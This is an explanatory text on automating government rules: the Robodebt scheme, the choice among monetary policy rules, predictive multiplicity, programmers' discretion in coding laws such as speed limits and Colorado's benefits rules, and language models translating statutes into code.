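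In early 2014 a group in the department's compliance branch, led by a director, Jason Ryman, began looking for a faster method. They proposed to apply the averaged income automatically and leave benefit recipients to prove it wrong. This required no new source of data. The main change was that averaging, previously a shortcut for cases where the evidence had run out, became the starting point for every case, and people now had to find records of their own pay, sometimes from five years earlier.

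Before the idea went to ministers, department staff tested averaging on cases from 2010–11, and 94 percent produced a debt. The test did not measure how often the person really owed one. A planning document from December 2014 recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06 percent. That figure is hard to interpret because the average could include many debts that were about right and some, like the one in the example, that were entirely false.

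#### The legal advice

Lawyers in Human Services worried about the accuracy of the debts and suggested that letters mention a possible debt without stating an amount. Ryman wrote that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". His branch believed the law already allowed averaging and only departmental policy prevented it.

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, disagreed. In November 2014 one of its officials advised colleagues that the method "does not accord with legislation", because the law assesses employment income by the fortnight. The official could not see how the government would defend such debts in court, particularly when it had the power to ask employers for the correct figures. On 18 December a lawyer in the department formally advised that debts based on averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Nobody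 passed this on to Human Services before Christmas. One Social Services official later told investigators that the proposal had seemed laughable, and another said it was bad enough to make them want to swear, but neither told Human Services at the time.

In January 2015 Ryman asked his own department's lawyers whether it could apply the result automatically when a person did not respond. He did not ask whether averaging itself was lawful, so their advice did not cover it. Scott Morrison, the new Minister for Social Services, had asked for ways to protect the welfare system against fraud and error. Officials offered him the averaging scheme among other proposals, and a January draft put the savings at an estimated A$1.2 billion before costs. Morrison let Human Services develop the scheme further in consultation with Social Services, and a Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March 2015. Averaging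 did most of the damage, but the later public inquiry found that the paper given to the committee mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.

The scheme had drawn public criticism by the end of 2016, and the department paused it in January 2017. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded that the scheme followed the law, and the department restarted it. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security legislation, and the scheme ended soon afterwards. According to Australia's financial regulator, APRA (2024), the government stopped raising debts from averaging alone in November 2019. The following year it cancelled all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised.

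#### The scale and the compensation

The unlawful debts totalled A$1.73 billion and were raised against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023) reports that the government had already collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 of them. Some people went without food, and some took their own lives, The New Daily (2026) reports.

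A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to give evidence, published its findings on the scheme in July 2023. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the statement that Prime Minister Albanese issued that day, quotes its description of the scheme as "neither fair nor legal". Its 57 recommendations include that the two departments document the basis for the assumptions and data they use when proposing such measures, and that proposals to ministers include any legal advice on whether the law would have to change (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023). Such records would help only if somebody checked them, since Human Services had written down the 13 percent increase in debts and carried on.

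The people affected had also gone to court, and in June 2021 the Federal Court approved a first settlement. The government would pay A$112 million, mostly as interest on money it had wrongly collected (Human Rights Law Centre, *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*). Their lawyers appealed in 2024, and on 23 June 2026 the court approved a new settlement with another A$475 million in compensation. The new settlement also includes up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*). Most fixed payments should arrive by March 2027, but people who choose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. The New Daily puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, twice what the January 2015 draft had expected it to save.

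#### The latest findings about officials

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who had run Human Services. The NACC at first decided not to investigate, but reversed that decision after its inspector criticised how it had handled a conflict of interest. It published its conclusions on 11 March 2026, according to its media release.

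NACC found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled officials in Social Services while the two departments were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. NACC found that the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made to the investigation could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

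## Choosing the formula or model

Two designers who agree on every input can still get different interest rates if they choose different formulas. With a neutral rate of 1 percent, inflation of 3 percent, long-run unemployment of 4.2 percent and actual unemployment of 4.3 percent, the Taylor rule gives 4.4 percent. Economists have proposed many other rules since 1993 and have not agreed on which is best.

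### The Federal Reserve's four rules

The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy* (2026), part of its July report to Congress, gives four rules that the FOMC regularly consults but declines to follow strictly. One is the Taylor rule in the unemployment version used above, and the others are:

Balanced-approach rule: rate = neutral rate + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 2 × (long-run unemployment − unemployment)

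First-difference rule: rate = last quarter's rate + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) − (unemployment − unemployment a year earlier)

Adjusted Taylor rule: rate = Taylor rule − past shortfall, but never below 0.125

The balanced-approach rule differs from the Taylor rule only in the factor of 2, which doubles the response to unemployment. Taylor considered this larger weight in a 1999 paper. With the numbers above, the rule gives 1 + 3 + 0.5 − 0.2, or 4.3 percent.

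The first-difference rule leaves out the neutral rate and long-run unemployment, which nobody can observe. It starts from the last interest rate, raises it if inflation is above 2 percent, and lowers it if unemployment has risen over the past year. For example, if the last rate was 3.6 percent, inflation adds 0.5 points, and unemployment rose by 0.2 points, the rule gives 3.6 + 0.5 − 0.2, or 3.9 percent.

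The adjusted Taylor rule is meant for deep slumps. During the pandemic recession, the Taylor rule prescribed interest rates far below zero, which a central bank can't deliver. The adjusted version keeps a running total of the cuts the bank could not make and subtracts it later. If that total is 1.5 percentage points and the Taylor rule's rate has risen back to 1 percent, the adjusted rule still keeps the rate at its floor of 0.125 percent. When there are no missed cuts to make up for, it gives the same 4.4 percent as the original rule.

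A designer can also smooth any of these rules by mixing the result with the last interest rate, so the rate moves in smaller steps. An even mix of the Taylor rule's 4.4 percent and a last rate of 3.6 percent gives 4.0 percent. Another conventional choice, which the Federal Reserve uses in one of its main economic models, puts a weight of 0.85 on the last rate and gives 3.72 percent. In the first half of 2026 the FOMC kept its rate between 3.50 and 3.75 percent. With these inputs, a critic could use the plain Taylor rule to argue that the rate was at least 0.65 percentage points too low, while a defender could use the heavily smoothed version to argue that it was right.

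Apart from heavy smoothing, the choice of formula seems to matter little in this example because unemployment is almost at its long-run level. Suppose unemployment rises by two points over a year, to 6.3 percent, while inflation stays at 3 percent and the last rate is still 3.6 percent.

| Rule | Rate with unemployment at 4.3 | Rate with unemployment at 6.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Balanced approach | 4.3 | 0.3 |
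| First difference | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Taylor, mixed evenly with the last rate | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The four results lie within half a point of each other in the calm economy but 2.7 points apart in the slump, when far more people depend on the decision. If unemployment then stayed at 6.3 percent for a year, the first-difference rule would start raising the rate by half a point every quarter, because it responds to changes in unemployment rather than its level. The Federal Reserve notes research suggesting that such rules often make employment and inflation more volatile than the Taylor and balanced-approach rules do. Their advantage is that a wrong estimate of the neutral rate can't affect them.

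The weight on unemployment in these formulas sets how far to move the interest rate in response to a point of unemployment. It depends on how bad that point is, which is what the weight in an objective function measures, and also on how strongly interest rates affect jobs. Someone who chooses a weight of 2 over 1 may therefore care more about unemployment, or may only believe that monetary policy is weak.

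Sometimes a change in the goal leads to a new formula. In August 2020 the FOMC said it would respond to "shortfalls" of employment from its maximum, rather than "deviations" as before. The Atlanta Fed's *Taylor Rule Utility*, a web tool that lets anyone build a version of the Taylor rule, includes a shortfalls option. If unemployment in the running example were 3.5 percent, the balanced-approach rule would give 5.9 percent. The shortfalls version does not respond to unemployment below the long-run level, so it would give 4.5 percent, 1.4 points lower.

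### Rules that use forecasts or total spending

A change in interest rates takes time to affect prices, so some economists replace past inflation in the formula with a forecast:

rate = neutral rate + expected inflation + 0.5 × (expected inflation − 2) + (long-run unemployment − unemployment)

If forecasters expect inflation to fall from 3 to 2.5 percent, the rule gives an interest rate of 3.65 percent instead of 4.4. Using the forecast can keep the rate from reacting to a price jump that will soon fade, but it makes the result depend on the forecasters' judgement, which the formula was supposed to exclude.

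Other rules respond to nominal spending, the total amount of money spent in the economy without any adjustment for inflation. The *Monetary Rules Report* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute for Economic Research, uses rules that amount to this:

rate = ½ × last rate + ½ × (neutral rate + 2 + spending gap)

The spending gap can be the difference between spending growth and a 4 percent target, which allows for 2 percent inflation and 2 percent real growth. If spending grows by 5 percent, the gap is 1 point, and with a previous rate of 3.6 percent the rule gives 3.8 percent. The gap can also be the difference between the level of spending and the level it would have reached by growing on target. This version corrects for past misses, which the growth version ignores. If spending fell a point short last year, this year's extra point closes the gap, and the rule gives 3.3 percent.

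Spending rules and the Taylor rule respond differently to oil shocks. Suppose a shock raises inflation by 2 points and lowers output by 2 percent. Total spending grows as fast as before, so a spending rule leaves the interest rate unchanged. Taylor's original formula adds 3 points for the inflation and subtracts 1 for the lost output, so it raises the rate by 2 points. The Daily Economy's *Monetary Policy Rules Suggest Fed Should Hold Steady in March* (2026) argues that spending is often the clearer guide in such a shock. A designer who picks a spending rule, like one who picks core inflation, decides in advance how to treat every oil shock and accepts the higher inflation that comes with it.

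A rule can also give only the direction in which interest rates should move, not their level. Christensen (2026), in *The Greenspan rule is still telling the Fed to hike*, uses one that he based on remarks Alan Greenspan made at an FOMC meeting in 1992, when he chaired the Federal Reserve. US consumer spending had grown by 6.2 percent over the year, above Christensen's target of around 4.5 percent, so he thinks interest rates should rise. His target is half a percentage point above the newsletter's because he estimates real growth at a little over 2.5 percent. Using his target in the newsletter's formula would lower the interest rate by a quarter of a point.

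### How far apart the published results are

The newsletter's results before six FOMC meetings show how the gaps between rules change. Its modified Taylor rule uses forecasts and smooths the result.

| Date of issue | Fed's range | Original Taylor | Modified Taylor | Spending growth | Spending level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 | 3.75–4.00 | 3.93 | 4.16 | 4.09 | 3.66 |
| 27 January 2026 | 3.50–3.75 | 3.94 | 4.00 | 5.83 | 4.24 |
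| 17 March 2026 | 3.50–3.75 | 4.45 | 4.03 | 3.74 | 4.01 |
| 28 April 2026 | 3.50–3.75 | 4.66 | 3.99 | 3.53 | 3.93 |
| 16 June 2026 | 3.50–3.75 | 5.91 | 4.11 | 3.86 | 3.69 |
| 28 July 2026 | 3.50–3.75 | 6.01 | 4.24 | 4.25 | 3.76 |

In December 2025 the four results lay within half a point of each other, but together they could justify any decision the committee was likely to consider. The spending-level rule supported a cut, the original Taylor rule no change, and the other two a slightly higher rate, and the committee chose to cut. By late July the results ran from 3.76 to 6.01 percent, all above the actual range.

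In January the spending-growth rule gave the highest rate of the four rules because spending had grown strongly in the third quarter of 2025. Seven weeks later its rate had fallen by about 2 points and was the lowest. Anyone who had automated the rule would have had to accept those swings or add more smoothing.

That same month, the Federal Reserve wrote that its own rules called for rates only "a little above" its range. Both descriptions can be right, because the Federal Reserve's figures were for the first quarter, which ended almost four months before the newsletter's late-July issue. Its rules also use core inflation, whereas the newsletter's original Taylor rule uses headline inflation.

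### Formula, input or date

Each source's share of the spread can be roughly estimated. New data alone raised the rate given by the newsletter's original Taylor rule from 4.45 percent in mid-March to 6.01 percent in late July. Based on the May figures, using core instead of headline inflation would lower the rate given by any Taylor rule by about a percentage point.

In July the original and modified Taylor rules produced interest rates almost 1.8 percentage points apart. If the modified rule puts half its weight on the last interest rate, as the newsletter's spending rules do, it would produce a rate of about 4.85 percent without this smoothing. Using forecast inflation instead of past inflation would then account for about 1.2 points of the difference, and smoothing for the other 0.6.

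The Atlanta Fed's tool allows a similar comparison, drawing three lines by default, all based on core inflation. The first two differ only in the weight on economic slack, 0.5 or 1.0. The third also uses 0.5, but with different estimates of slack and the neutral rate. CRE Daily's *Fed Rate Policy Drifts From Taylor Rule Signals* gives the three results as 4.91, 4.68 and 6.15 percent, at a time when the Fed's range was 3.50 to 3.75. If these are in the tool's order, doubling the weight moved the rate by less than a quarter of a point, while changing the estimates moved it by about one and a quarter. The estimates seem to matter more than the weight here, but only because unemployment was close to its long-run level. In the slump example above, doubling the weight moved the rate by 2.1 points.

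The gap between the rules and the actual rate had grown by the autumn. On 20 September the tool's default results ranged from 5.32 to 6.54 percent, while the actual rate was 3.88 percent (Chinn, 2026, *Where Should We Be, Taylor Rule Wise?*). The FOMC had just raised its range to 3.75 to 4 percent, its first increase in more than three years. It left the range unchanged on 28 October, although two members, Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, voted for another quarter point (KJZZ, 2026, *Fed holds interest rates steady even as inflation remains stubborn*). Chinn (2026), in *The Taylor Rule and Today’s Dissents*, pointed out that results from two separate Taylor-rule tools supported the dissenters' position that day.

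### Seven rules and three forecasts

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland made a more systematic comparison in 2016, in *Federal Funds Rates Based on Seven Simple Monetary Policy Rules*. They chose seven rules that represented the research literature and ran each on three economic forecasts: a survey of professional forecasters, the Congressional Budget Office's forecast, and one from the bank's own statistical model. For the second quarter of 2016, the highest and lowest results were 2.7 percentage points apart. The middle half of the results spanned 0.9 points at first and up to 1.4 points over the next two years. These differences are large, given that the median result was only 0.7 percent at the start.

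Disagreement between forecasters explains only part of this. When the economists used a single forecast for all the rules, the highest and lowest results still differed by 1.7 to 3.1 points. Some of the remaining gap comes from inputs, because a "rule" in this literature often includes a choice of data. One of the seven rules uses headline inflation and another uses core inflation. Two others have identical formulas but set the neutral rate at 1 percent and 0.2 percent. Because both put a weight of 0.8 on the previous interest rate, this difference changes the result by only 0.16 points in the first quarter.

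The economists acknowledge that they took each forecast as given, although in reality a higher interest rate would slow the economy and change the forecast. A later table in the Cleveland Fed's *Simple Monetary Policy Rules* shows how much this can matter. With the forecast from the bank's model, the first-difference rule rises from 5.27 to 7.04 and then 9.42 percent over the dates shown, while the Taylor rule stays between 3.0 and 3.3 percent. The first-difference rule starts from its own previous result, so it keeps climbing as long as the forecast includes a reason to raise rates. If a central bank had set its rate at 7 percent, the slower economy would probably have removed that reason long before the rate reached 9 percent.

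In *Monetary Policy Report* (December 2025), the Philadelphia Fed economists Arias and Drautzburg ran four interest-rate rules in a model where households and firms react to policy. Under their baseline rule, estimated from the central bank's past behaviour, the interest rate peaked at 4.5 percent in 2026. It reached 4.9 and 5.1 percent under two Taylor rules without smoothing, and stayed flat through the end of 2026 under a heavily smoothed rule. By the end of 2028, the rate was near 3 percent under all four. In this model, the choice of formula affected the interest rate for about two years.

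The rules with higher interest rates also produced more inflation. They respond less to inflation in the long run than the baseline does, and more to economic slack. Households and firms in the model know this, so they expect the central bank to tolerate higher prices, and they spend and set prices accordingly. Borrowing is cheaper than under the baseline after adjusting for expected inflation, even though the nominal rate is higher. A designer who wanted to be tough on inflation could therefore pick the wrong rule by choosing the one with the highest rate today. The Philadelphia Fed's *Monetary Policy Benchmarks* (2026) found the same pattern in March.

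### The case for a disputed rule

Economists who favour rules can accept most of this. Continuum Economics' *Taylor Rules for Uncertain Times* argues that rules are valuable, even if they do not identify the correct interest rate, because they force people to state their assumptions. The claim that policy is too loose may mean many things, but when an economist gets 6 percent from a Taylor rule, others can ask which inflation figure they used.

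Rules can exclude some options even when their results differ. Chinn's September chart also marks the 1 percent interest rate that President Trump wanted. The rates from the three default rules differed by more than a percentage point, but the lowest was more than 4 points above 1 percent.

Rules also agree more often on the direction of change than on the level. Schaffer reports in *Nearly All Monetary Rules Say The Fed Should Raise Rates* that 11 of the 12 estimates behind the newsletter's results pointed to a higher rate in June 2026. FXStreet (2024) notes that in December 2018 various rules gave rates from 2.03 to 4.66 percent, while the actual range was 2.25 to 2.50, and suggests paying more attention to the recommended change than to the level. But the 12 estimates share much of their data, so they are not independent, and in December 2025 the rules disagreed even on direction. The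 rules seem to agree when inflation is far from its target, which is also when a committee least needs a formula to see the problem.

The Cato Institute's *Make the Fed's Report to Congress Worth Reading* proposes that Congress require the Federal Reserve to publish the results of at least two standard rules in every report, justify any gap between them and the actual interest rate, and explain any change in the rules' weights or inputs. It criticizes the July report for acknowledging such a gap without giving a specific reason. Later that month, three committee members voted to raise the rate, and the committee raised it in September.

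This requirement would make departures more visible, but the Federal Reserve would still choose the two rules. A rule that puts a weight of 0.85 on the last interest rate is standard in the literature, and its result will nearly always be close to the rate the committee has just set. To learn much from the comparison, Congress would need to ask for a rule that leaves out the last rate.

A committee can consult several rules without following any of them, but an automatic system must produce a single answer. Averaging the rules would still require somebody to decide which rules to include and whether to use the mean or the median. For the newsletter's four July results, the mean is 4.57 percent and the median is 4.25 percent.

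Another option is to choose the formula that best matches past decisions. Crawley, Goodwin and colleagues (2026) found in *Double Inertia, Taylor Rules, and Monetary Policy Gradualism* that a rule that smooths both the interest rate and the pace at which it changes explains more than twice as much of the variation in US rate changes as a rule that smooths only the rate. A system built on the better-fitting rule would reproduce the FOMC's habits, as would one with weights inferred from past votes.

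### Equally accurate models, different decisions

Several models may also fit past data equally well but disagree about particular cases, so fit alone is not enough to choose between them. Marx, Calmon and Ustun named this predictive multiplicity in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020). It matters most when a model makes decisions about individual people.

Suppose a benefits agency tests two fraud-detection models on 100 old claims, and each gets 90 right. If both make the same ten mistakes, they agree on every claim, and it doesn't matter which one the agency buys. If they make different mistakes, they disagree on 20 claims. If a third model also gets 90 right but makes ten mistakes that neither of the others makes, the results of 30 claims depend on which model the agency picks. The agency can't use accuracy to choose, because all three models are equally accurate.

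Marx and colleagues proposed two measures of this, both of which compare the most accurate model available with alternatives that are almost as accurate. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one of the alternatives. Discrepancy is the largest share whose prediction would change under any single alternative. If the agency in the example starts from the first model, ambiguity is 30 percent and discrepancy is 20 percent.

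A study of defendants' records from Broward County, Florida, where courts had used a commercial tool to predict reoffending, found a model that was at most 1 percentage point less accurate than the best one but gave a different prediction for over 17 percent of people. For 44 percent of people, the prediction depended on which model within that margin was chosen. The study looked only at simple linear models, so a developer who also considered more complicated ones could have had even more to choose from.

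The two care-management lists in Washington State also ranked patients differently, but they had different goals, so people could argue about which goal was better. Here the models have the same goal, the same data and nearly the same accuracy, so a defendant whom one model classifies as dangerous and another as safe cannot argue that the second model's goal is better.

Many training methods start from random numbers, and changing the starting number can be enough to produce a model that is just as accurate but treats some people differently. A developer who trains only one model therefore unknowingly chooses how those people are treated. If the developers train many models, the agency can reduce this arbitrariness by taking a majority vote or by sending the cases on which the models disagree to a person. It can also choose among the equally accurate models, for instance by picking the one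 that makes the fewest errors about a disadvantaged group or the one that staff find easiest to explain.

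## Turning a rule into computer code

Once a central bank has chosen a formula and its inputs, a programmer still has to turn them into code. Take the Taylor rule with the inputs used so far. Statistical offices publish inflation to one decimal place, but they also publish the price index, which can be used to calculate inflation more exactly. Suppose the published figure is 3.0 percent and the unrounded one is 2.97. The rule gives an interest rate of 4.4 percent with the published figure and 4.355 percent with the unrounded one. Central banks usually move rates in quarter points, so the program then rounds the result. The nearest quarter point is 4.5 percent in the first case and 4.25 percent in the second, a difference of $2,500 a year in interest on a $1 million loan. The formula does not specify when to round, so the programmer decides, perhaps without noticing.

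### Ten speed readings

A speed limit looks like one of the easiest laws to automate. Suppose a sensor in a car takes one reading a second on a road with a limit of 60 miles per hour, and records these ten speeds:

58, 61, 62, 59, 63, 66, 64, 60, 61, 59

Four programmers could reasonably count the offences in four ways.

| What the program fines | Number of fines |
|---|---|
| Each reading above 60 | 6 |
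| Each unbroken run of readings above 60 | 3 |
| Each unbroken run of readings more than 5 above the limit | 1 |
| Each unbroken run of readings more than 10 above the limit | 0 |

Smaller choices also change the number of fines. If an offence ends only when the car drops below 60, the second program gives two fines instead of three, because a reading of exactly 60 no longer ends an offence. If the sensor misses the fourth reading, the programmer has to decide whether to assume the car kept speeding through the gap, and that choice also determines whether the driver gets two fines or three. Under the first program, the total depends on how often the sensor takes a reading. A driver who spends an hour at 61 gets 3,600 fines if it takes one reading a second and 7,200 if it takes two.

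The order of the steps can matter too. Suppose a law limits food aid to families with incomes of up to $1,500 a month and, in another clause, lets them deduct their phone bill. A family that earns $1,540 and pays $60 for its phone gets the aid if the software subtracts the bill before checking the limit, but nothing if it checks the limit first.

### Fifty-two programmers and one commute

Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti measured how much such choices can vary in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They paired speed data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius with a realistic set of speed limits they had compiled by hand. They asked 52 programmers to write software that would find the violations and issue mock tickets. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US Army's academy, and had two weeks, according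 to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013).

The researchers asked one group to enforce the letter of the law and another to enforce its intent. A third group received a detailed written specification, which a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked and the researchers also explained aloud.

The students each worked alone on the same hour-long drive. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that their programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. Students who followed the letter of the law found that their programs ticketed the driver far more often than a police officer would, since most officers tolerate 5 or 10 miles per hour over the limit. The specification narrowed the differences between programs but did not eliminate them.

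The students had no legal training and could not consult one another, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much two professional teams would disagree. A professional team would also test its program and would surely notice if one commute produced hundreds of fines. But the team would still have to choose a way of counting violations, and drivers would never learn that another team might have fined them half as often.

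During the drive, the car went over the speed limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly at the limit. Practical Ethics treats this as a reason to allow a margin, and raises the question of whether legislators ever wanted the police to catch every violation of a minor law. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues later argued in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) that legislators wrote many laws assuming officers would be lenient. If so, code that follows the text exactly changes the law's effect.

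Some automated systems already tolerate small violations. Red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 30 miles per hour travels 4 to 9 feet. This tolerance serves the same purpose as an officer's leniency, but somebody chose it once for all drivers. Hartzog and colleagues propose that when an agency automates one stage of enforcement, such as detecting offences, it should preserve human judgement at another, such as deciding on the penalty.

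### Colorado's 900 incorrect rules

Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the Colorado Benefits Management System, the software that works out who qualifies for public benefits in the state. The count comes from *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008), which relied largely on the state's own notes about corrections to the software, so it covers only the errors that somebody had found.

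One incorrect rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income limits that no law authorised. Another refused it to pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". The system also cut off food stamps to people with past drug problems, which Colorado law prohibited, and failed to offer food stamps to people with permanent disabilities. It did not accept phone bills as a household expense. Other errors gave food stamps to students who worked too few hours to qualify.

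The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions in this period, up to 11,000 a month. Some errors lasted long after the state could have known of them. The Denver Post reported the problem with cancer patients in May 2005, but programmers did not correct the rule until March 2007. Meanwhile, county staff entered fictitious data to get the right answer from the system, and officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for working around its faults. In 2008 Colorado repaid the federal government $9.4 million for errors in processing food stamps, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026).

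The programmers who coded these rules worked for the state departments responsible for the benefits, while an outside company, EDS, built the part of the software that applied them. Outsourcing therefore does not explain the errors. Citron suggests that they arose because programmers rarely know benefits policy well and are tempted to reduce a complicated rule to yes-or-no questions. Federal law, for example, limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer who coded only the three-month limit would cut off people whom the law protected.

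Choices about screens and menus can have the same effect as a wrong rule. In 2005, people in Florida could apply for benefits only through an online form, and its menu had no option for relatives applying on behalf of a child, though state law entitled them to apply. Staff could not overrule the form.

#### Mistake or discretion?

Citron's legal argument starts from two safeguards in American law. An agency that makes a general rule usually has to publish a draft and invite comments, while an agency that decides one person's case has to give that person notice and a chance to be heard. Benefits software makes general rules and decides individual cases in one step. Programmers who alter a rule while coding it create a new policy for everyone without public comment. An applicant who requests a hearing is unlikely to discover the change, because the system may keep no record of how it reached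 its decision. Citron concludes that programmers have vast discretion over policy and that nobody can effectively review how they use it.

Most of what happened in Colorado was not quite discretion, because no law permitted the state to refuse pregnant women Medicaid on those grounds. A later article, *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), describes wrong rules in benefits systems as more often the result of mistakes or inattention. The distinction affects the remedy, because officials can prove a mistake by comparing the code with the law, but when a law has several possible readings, as a speed limit does, the comparison will not show which one to use. Citron's point about review applies in both situations, since a claimant who cannot see the rule cannot tell whether it is a mistake or a debatable reading.

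The difficulty of automating a policy can also influence which policy officials choose. Citron cites an account from Massachusetts, where technical staff talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. The code would match the written rule perfectly, but officials had chosen that rule partly because it was easier to automate.

Citron regards Colorado as a worst case, but thinks less dramatic errors elsewhere would be more likely to stay hidden. Colorado still uses the system. The consulting firm Deloitte has maintained its code since 2018, at a cost of at least $315 million by the end of fiscal year 2025, according to the Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025).

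### Publishing the law as software

Under "rules as code", a government publishes an official software version of a law, or drafts the text and the software together, so that agencies and companies do not each have to write their own. Everyone could then at least criticise the same program.

Researchers designed a programming language, M++, to describe the provisions of the French tax code. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) explains that programs in M++ follow the code section by section and clause by clause, so they are meant to calculate the right tax bill through the same steps as the law. A lawyer can then check each clause against the matching piece of code. The language also makes it possible to prove mathematically that a program does what its formal description requires. Such a proof would catch an arithmetic error, but not a description that misinterprets what the legislature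 meant.

In *Digital Delegation Doctrine*, Solowey (2019) suggests that the US Congress could write monetary policy as code. If the central bank issued digital money directly to citizens' accounts, a program could change interest rates or pay out new money whenever inflation or spending crossed a set level. The Supreme Court requires Congress to supply an "intelligible principle" when it hands power to an agency, and Solowey argues that this test resembles a computer scientist's definition of an algorithm.

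The main example is a tariff law that the Court upheld in 1928. Congress had told the president to adjust tariffs to equalise production costs at home and abroad. In code this is one subtraction, but the programmer needs a definition of production cost. Suppose a product costs $10 to make in the United States and $7 abroad, which gives a tariff of $3. If the definition also includes interest on the factories' debts, the costs might rise to $11 and $7.50, and the tariff would become $3.50. The Court acknowledged that the difference in costs might be hard to determine exactly. Solowey replies that an economist could settle on a workable definition, which is true, but the economist would then be setting part of the tariff.

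Solowey accepts that whoever translates instructions into code, in Congress or at an agency, makes some interpretive choices. Code has the advantage that fewer people may stand between the policy and its effect, so supervisors have fewer places to check. But an economist who can't read the program may not notice when it departs from the policy, and members of Congress would have the same difficulty with a bill written in software. They would also need to decide whether the text or the code prevails when the two conflict.

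Some legal scholars expect these problems to be small if governments automate only precise laws, such as tax rules, and leave out those that depend on a judgement of guilt or fairness. The speeding experiment is evidence against this, because a speed limit is about as precise as a law can be. It also suggests an inexpensive test for any draft rule. An agency could ask several people to code the rule separately, run their programs on the same cases and compare the results. Each difference would point to a choice the drafters had left open, and they could settle it before anyone paid a fine.

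### Language models as translators

Coding a law by hand is slow, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn 13 US state laws into Python. These laws require organisations to tell people when their personal data has leaked. Almost all of the code compiled without errors. Its correctness scores were high and fell only slightly on laws unlike the examples in the model's instructions.

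A high compilation rate is the less useful of these results, since Colorado's incorrect rules also ran for years. Checking whether a translation reaches the right decisions requires running it on cases. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) does this for the Dutch Environment and Planning Act, comparing the outcomes of AI-written decision models with those of models that experts had already built by hand. This is a much better test, although it measures agreement with one team's reading of the law. An AI-written model would score lower for a different but defensible reading and higher for repeating the experts' mistake.

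Errors can also get past the person who checks the code. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a small trial in which a January 2024 version of ChatGPT converted four legal statements into a formal logic for obligations. In one case, the model relied on a software interface that did not exist. The researcher had developed the framework with the same model and told it to correct any errors that came up, but did not notice three of the failures until writing the paper. The trial was too small, and the model too old, to show much about how often current systems make errors. The missed errors are more worrying, because better models will probably make fewer but subtler mistakes, which are harder for a reviewer to spot.

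Ho, Martin and colleagues report in *Evaluation as Due Process* that understaffed state agencies in the United States are already experimenting with AI to administer benefits, and that one claims its system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. Colorado's programmers at least left tables of rules that lawyers could compare with the statutes. Officials who buy a system that has taught itself would need to ask for a similar table and find people who know the law well enough to check it.

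### What a better specification can do

A good specification reduces the programmer's freedom. It narrowed the spread of results in the speeding experiment, and AI models that wrote prediction programs for Zhang and Coston almost always got them right once the instructions named the target and the method. In the example with ten readings, one sentence would be enough for every competent programmer to write code that issues one fine: "Fine the driver once for each unbroken run of readings more than 5 miles per hour above the limit."

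Someone still chooses between one fine and none, but that person is now whoever wrote 5 in that sentence instead of 10. This is a real improvement if the author is a legislator or a police chief, because the public can read the sentence, object to it and vote its author out. It is a smaller improvement if the author is a consultant and nobody publishes the document. An agency that keeps even an excellent specification secret gains little beyond consistency, because the people who could contest the choice cannot see it.

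Specifications help less against errors like Colorado's. Federal regulations already set out in detail who should receive food stamps, and programmers still coded them wrongly. Testing would have helped more. A benefits lawyer could have described a few dozen imaginary applicants, such as a pregnant woman, a patient with breast cancer and a student with a part-time job, and recorded the correct decision for each. Running these cases before the launch would have exposed several of the errors Citron lists.

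Specifications and test cases cannot cover situations that their authors did not think of. Hartzog told Ars Technica that with automated enforcement "you have to be able to predict different circumstances" before the law takes effect. A police officer who stops a car doing 75 and finds an injured child on the back seat can escort the car to the hospital, but the program will send a fine unless somebody wrote an exception for emergencies and gave the program a way to detect them.

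## Deciding what the system puts out and what follows from it

A speeding program could use the same readings to send a fine, report the driver's speed, rank the week's fastest drivers, or suggest a warning to an officer. The designer picks the form of the output, and that form determines how much other people still have to judge. The table shows five forms of output that a model that detects fraud in benefit claims could produce.

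| Form of output | Example | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 34 percent chance of fraud | Whether 34 is high, and what to do about it |
| Rank | 212th most suspicious of 5,000 claims | How far down the list to go |
| Yes or no | Flagged | What happens to flagged claims |
| Recommendation | Suspend the payment | Whether to agree |
| Automatic action | The payment stops | Whether to restore it if the claimant complains |

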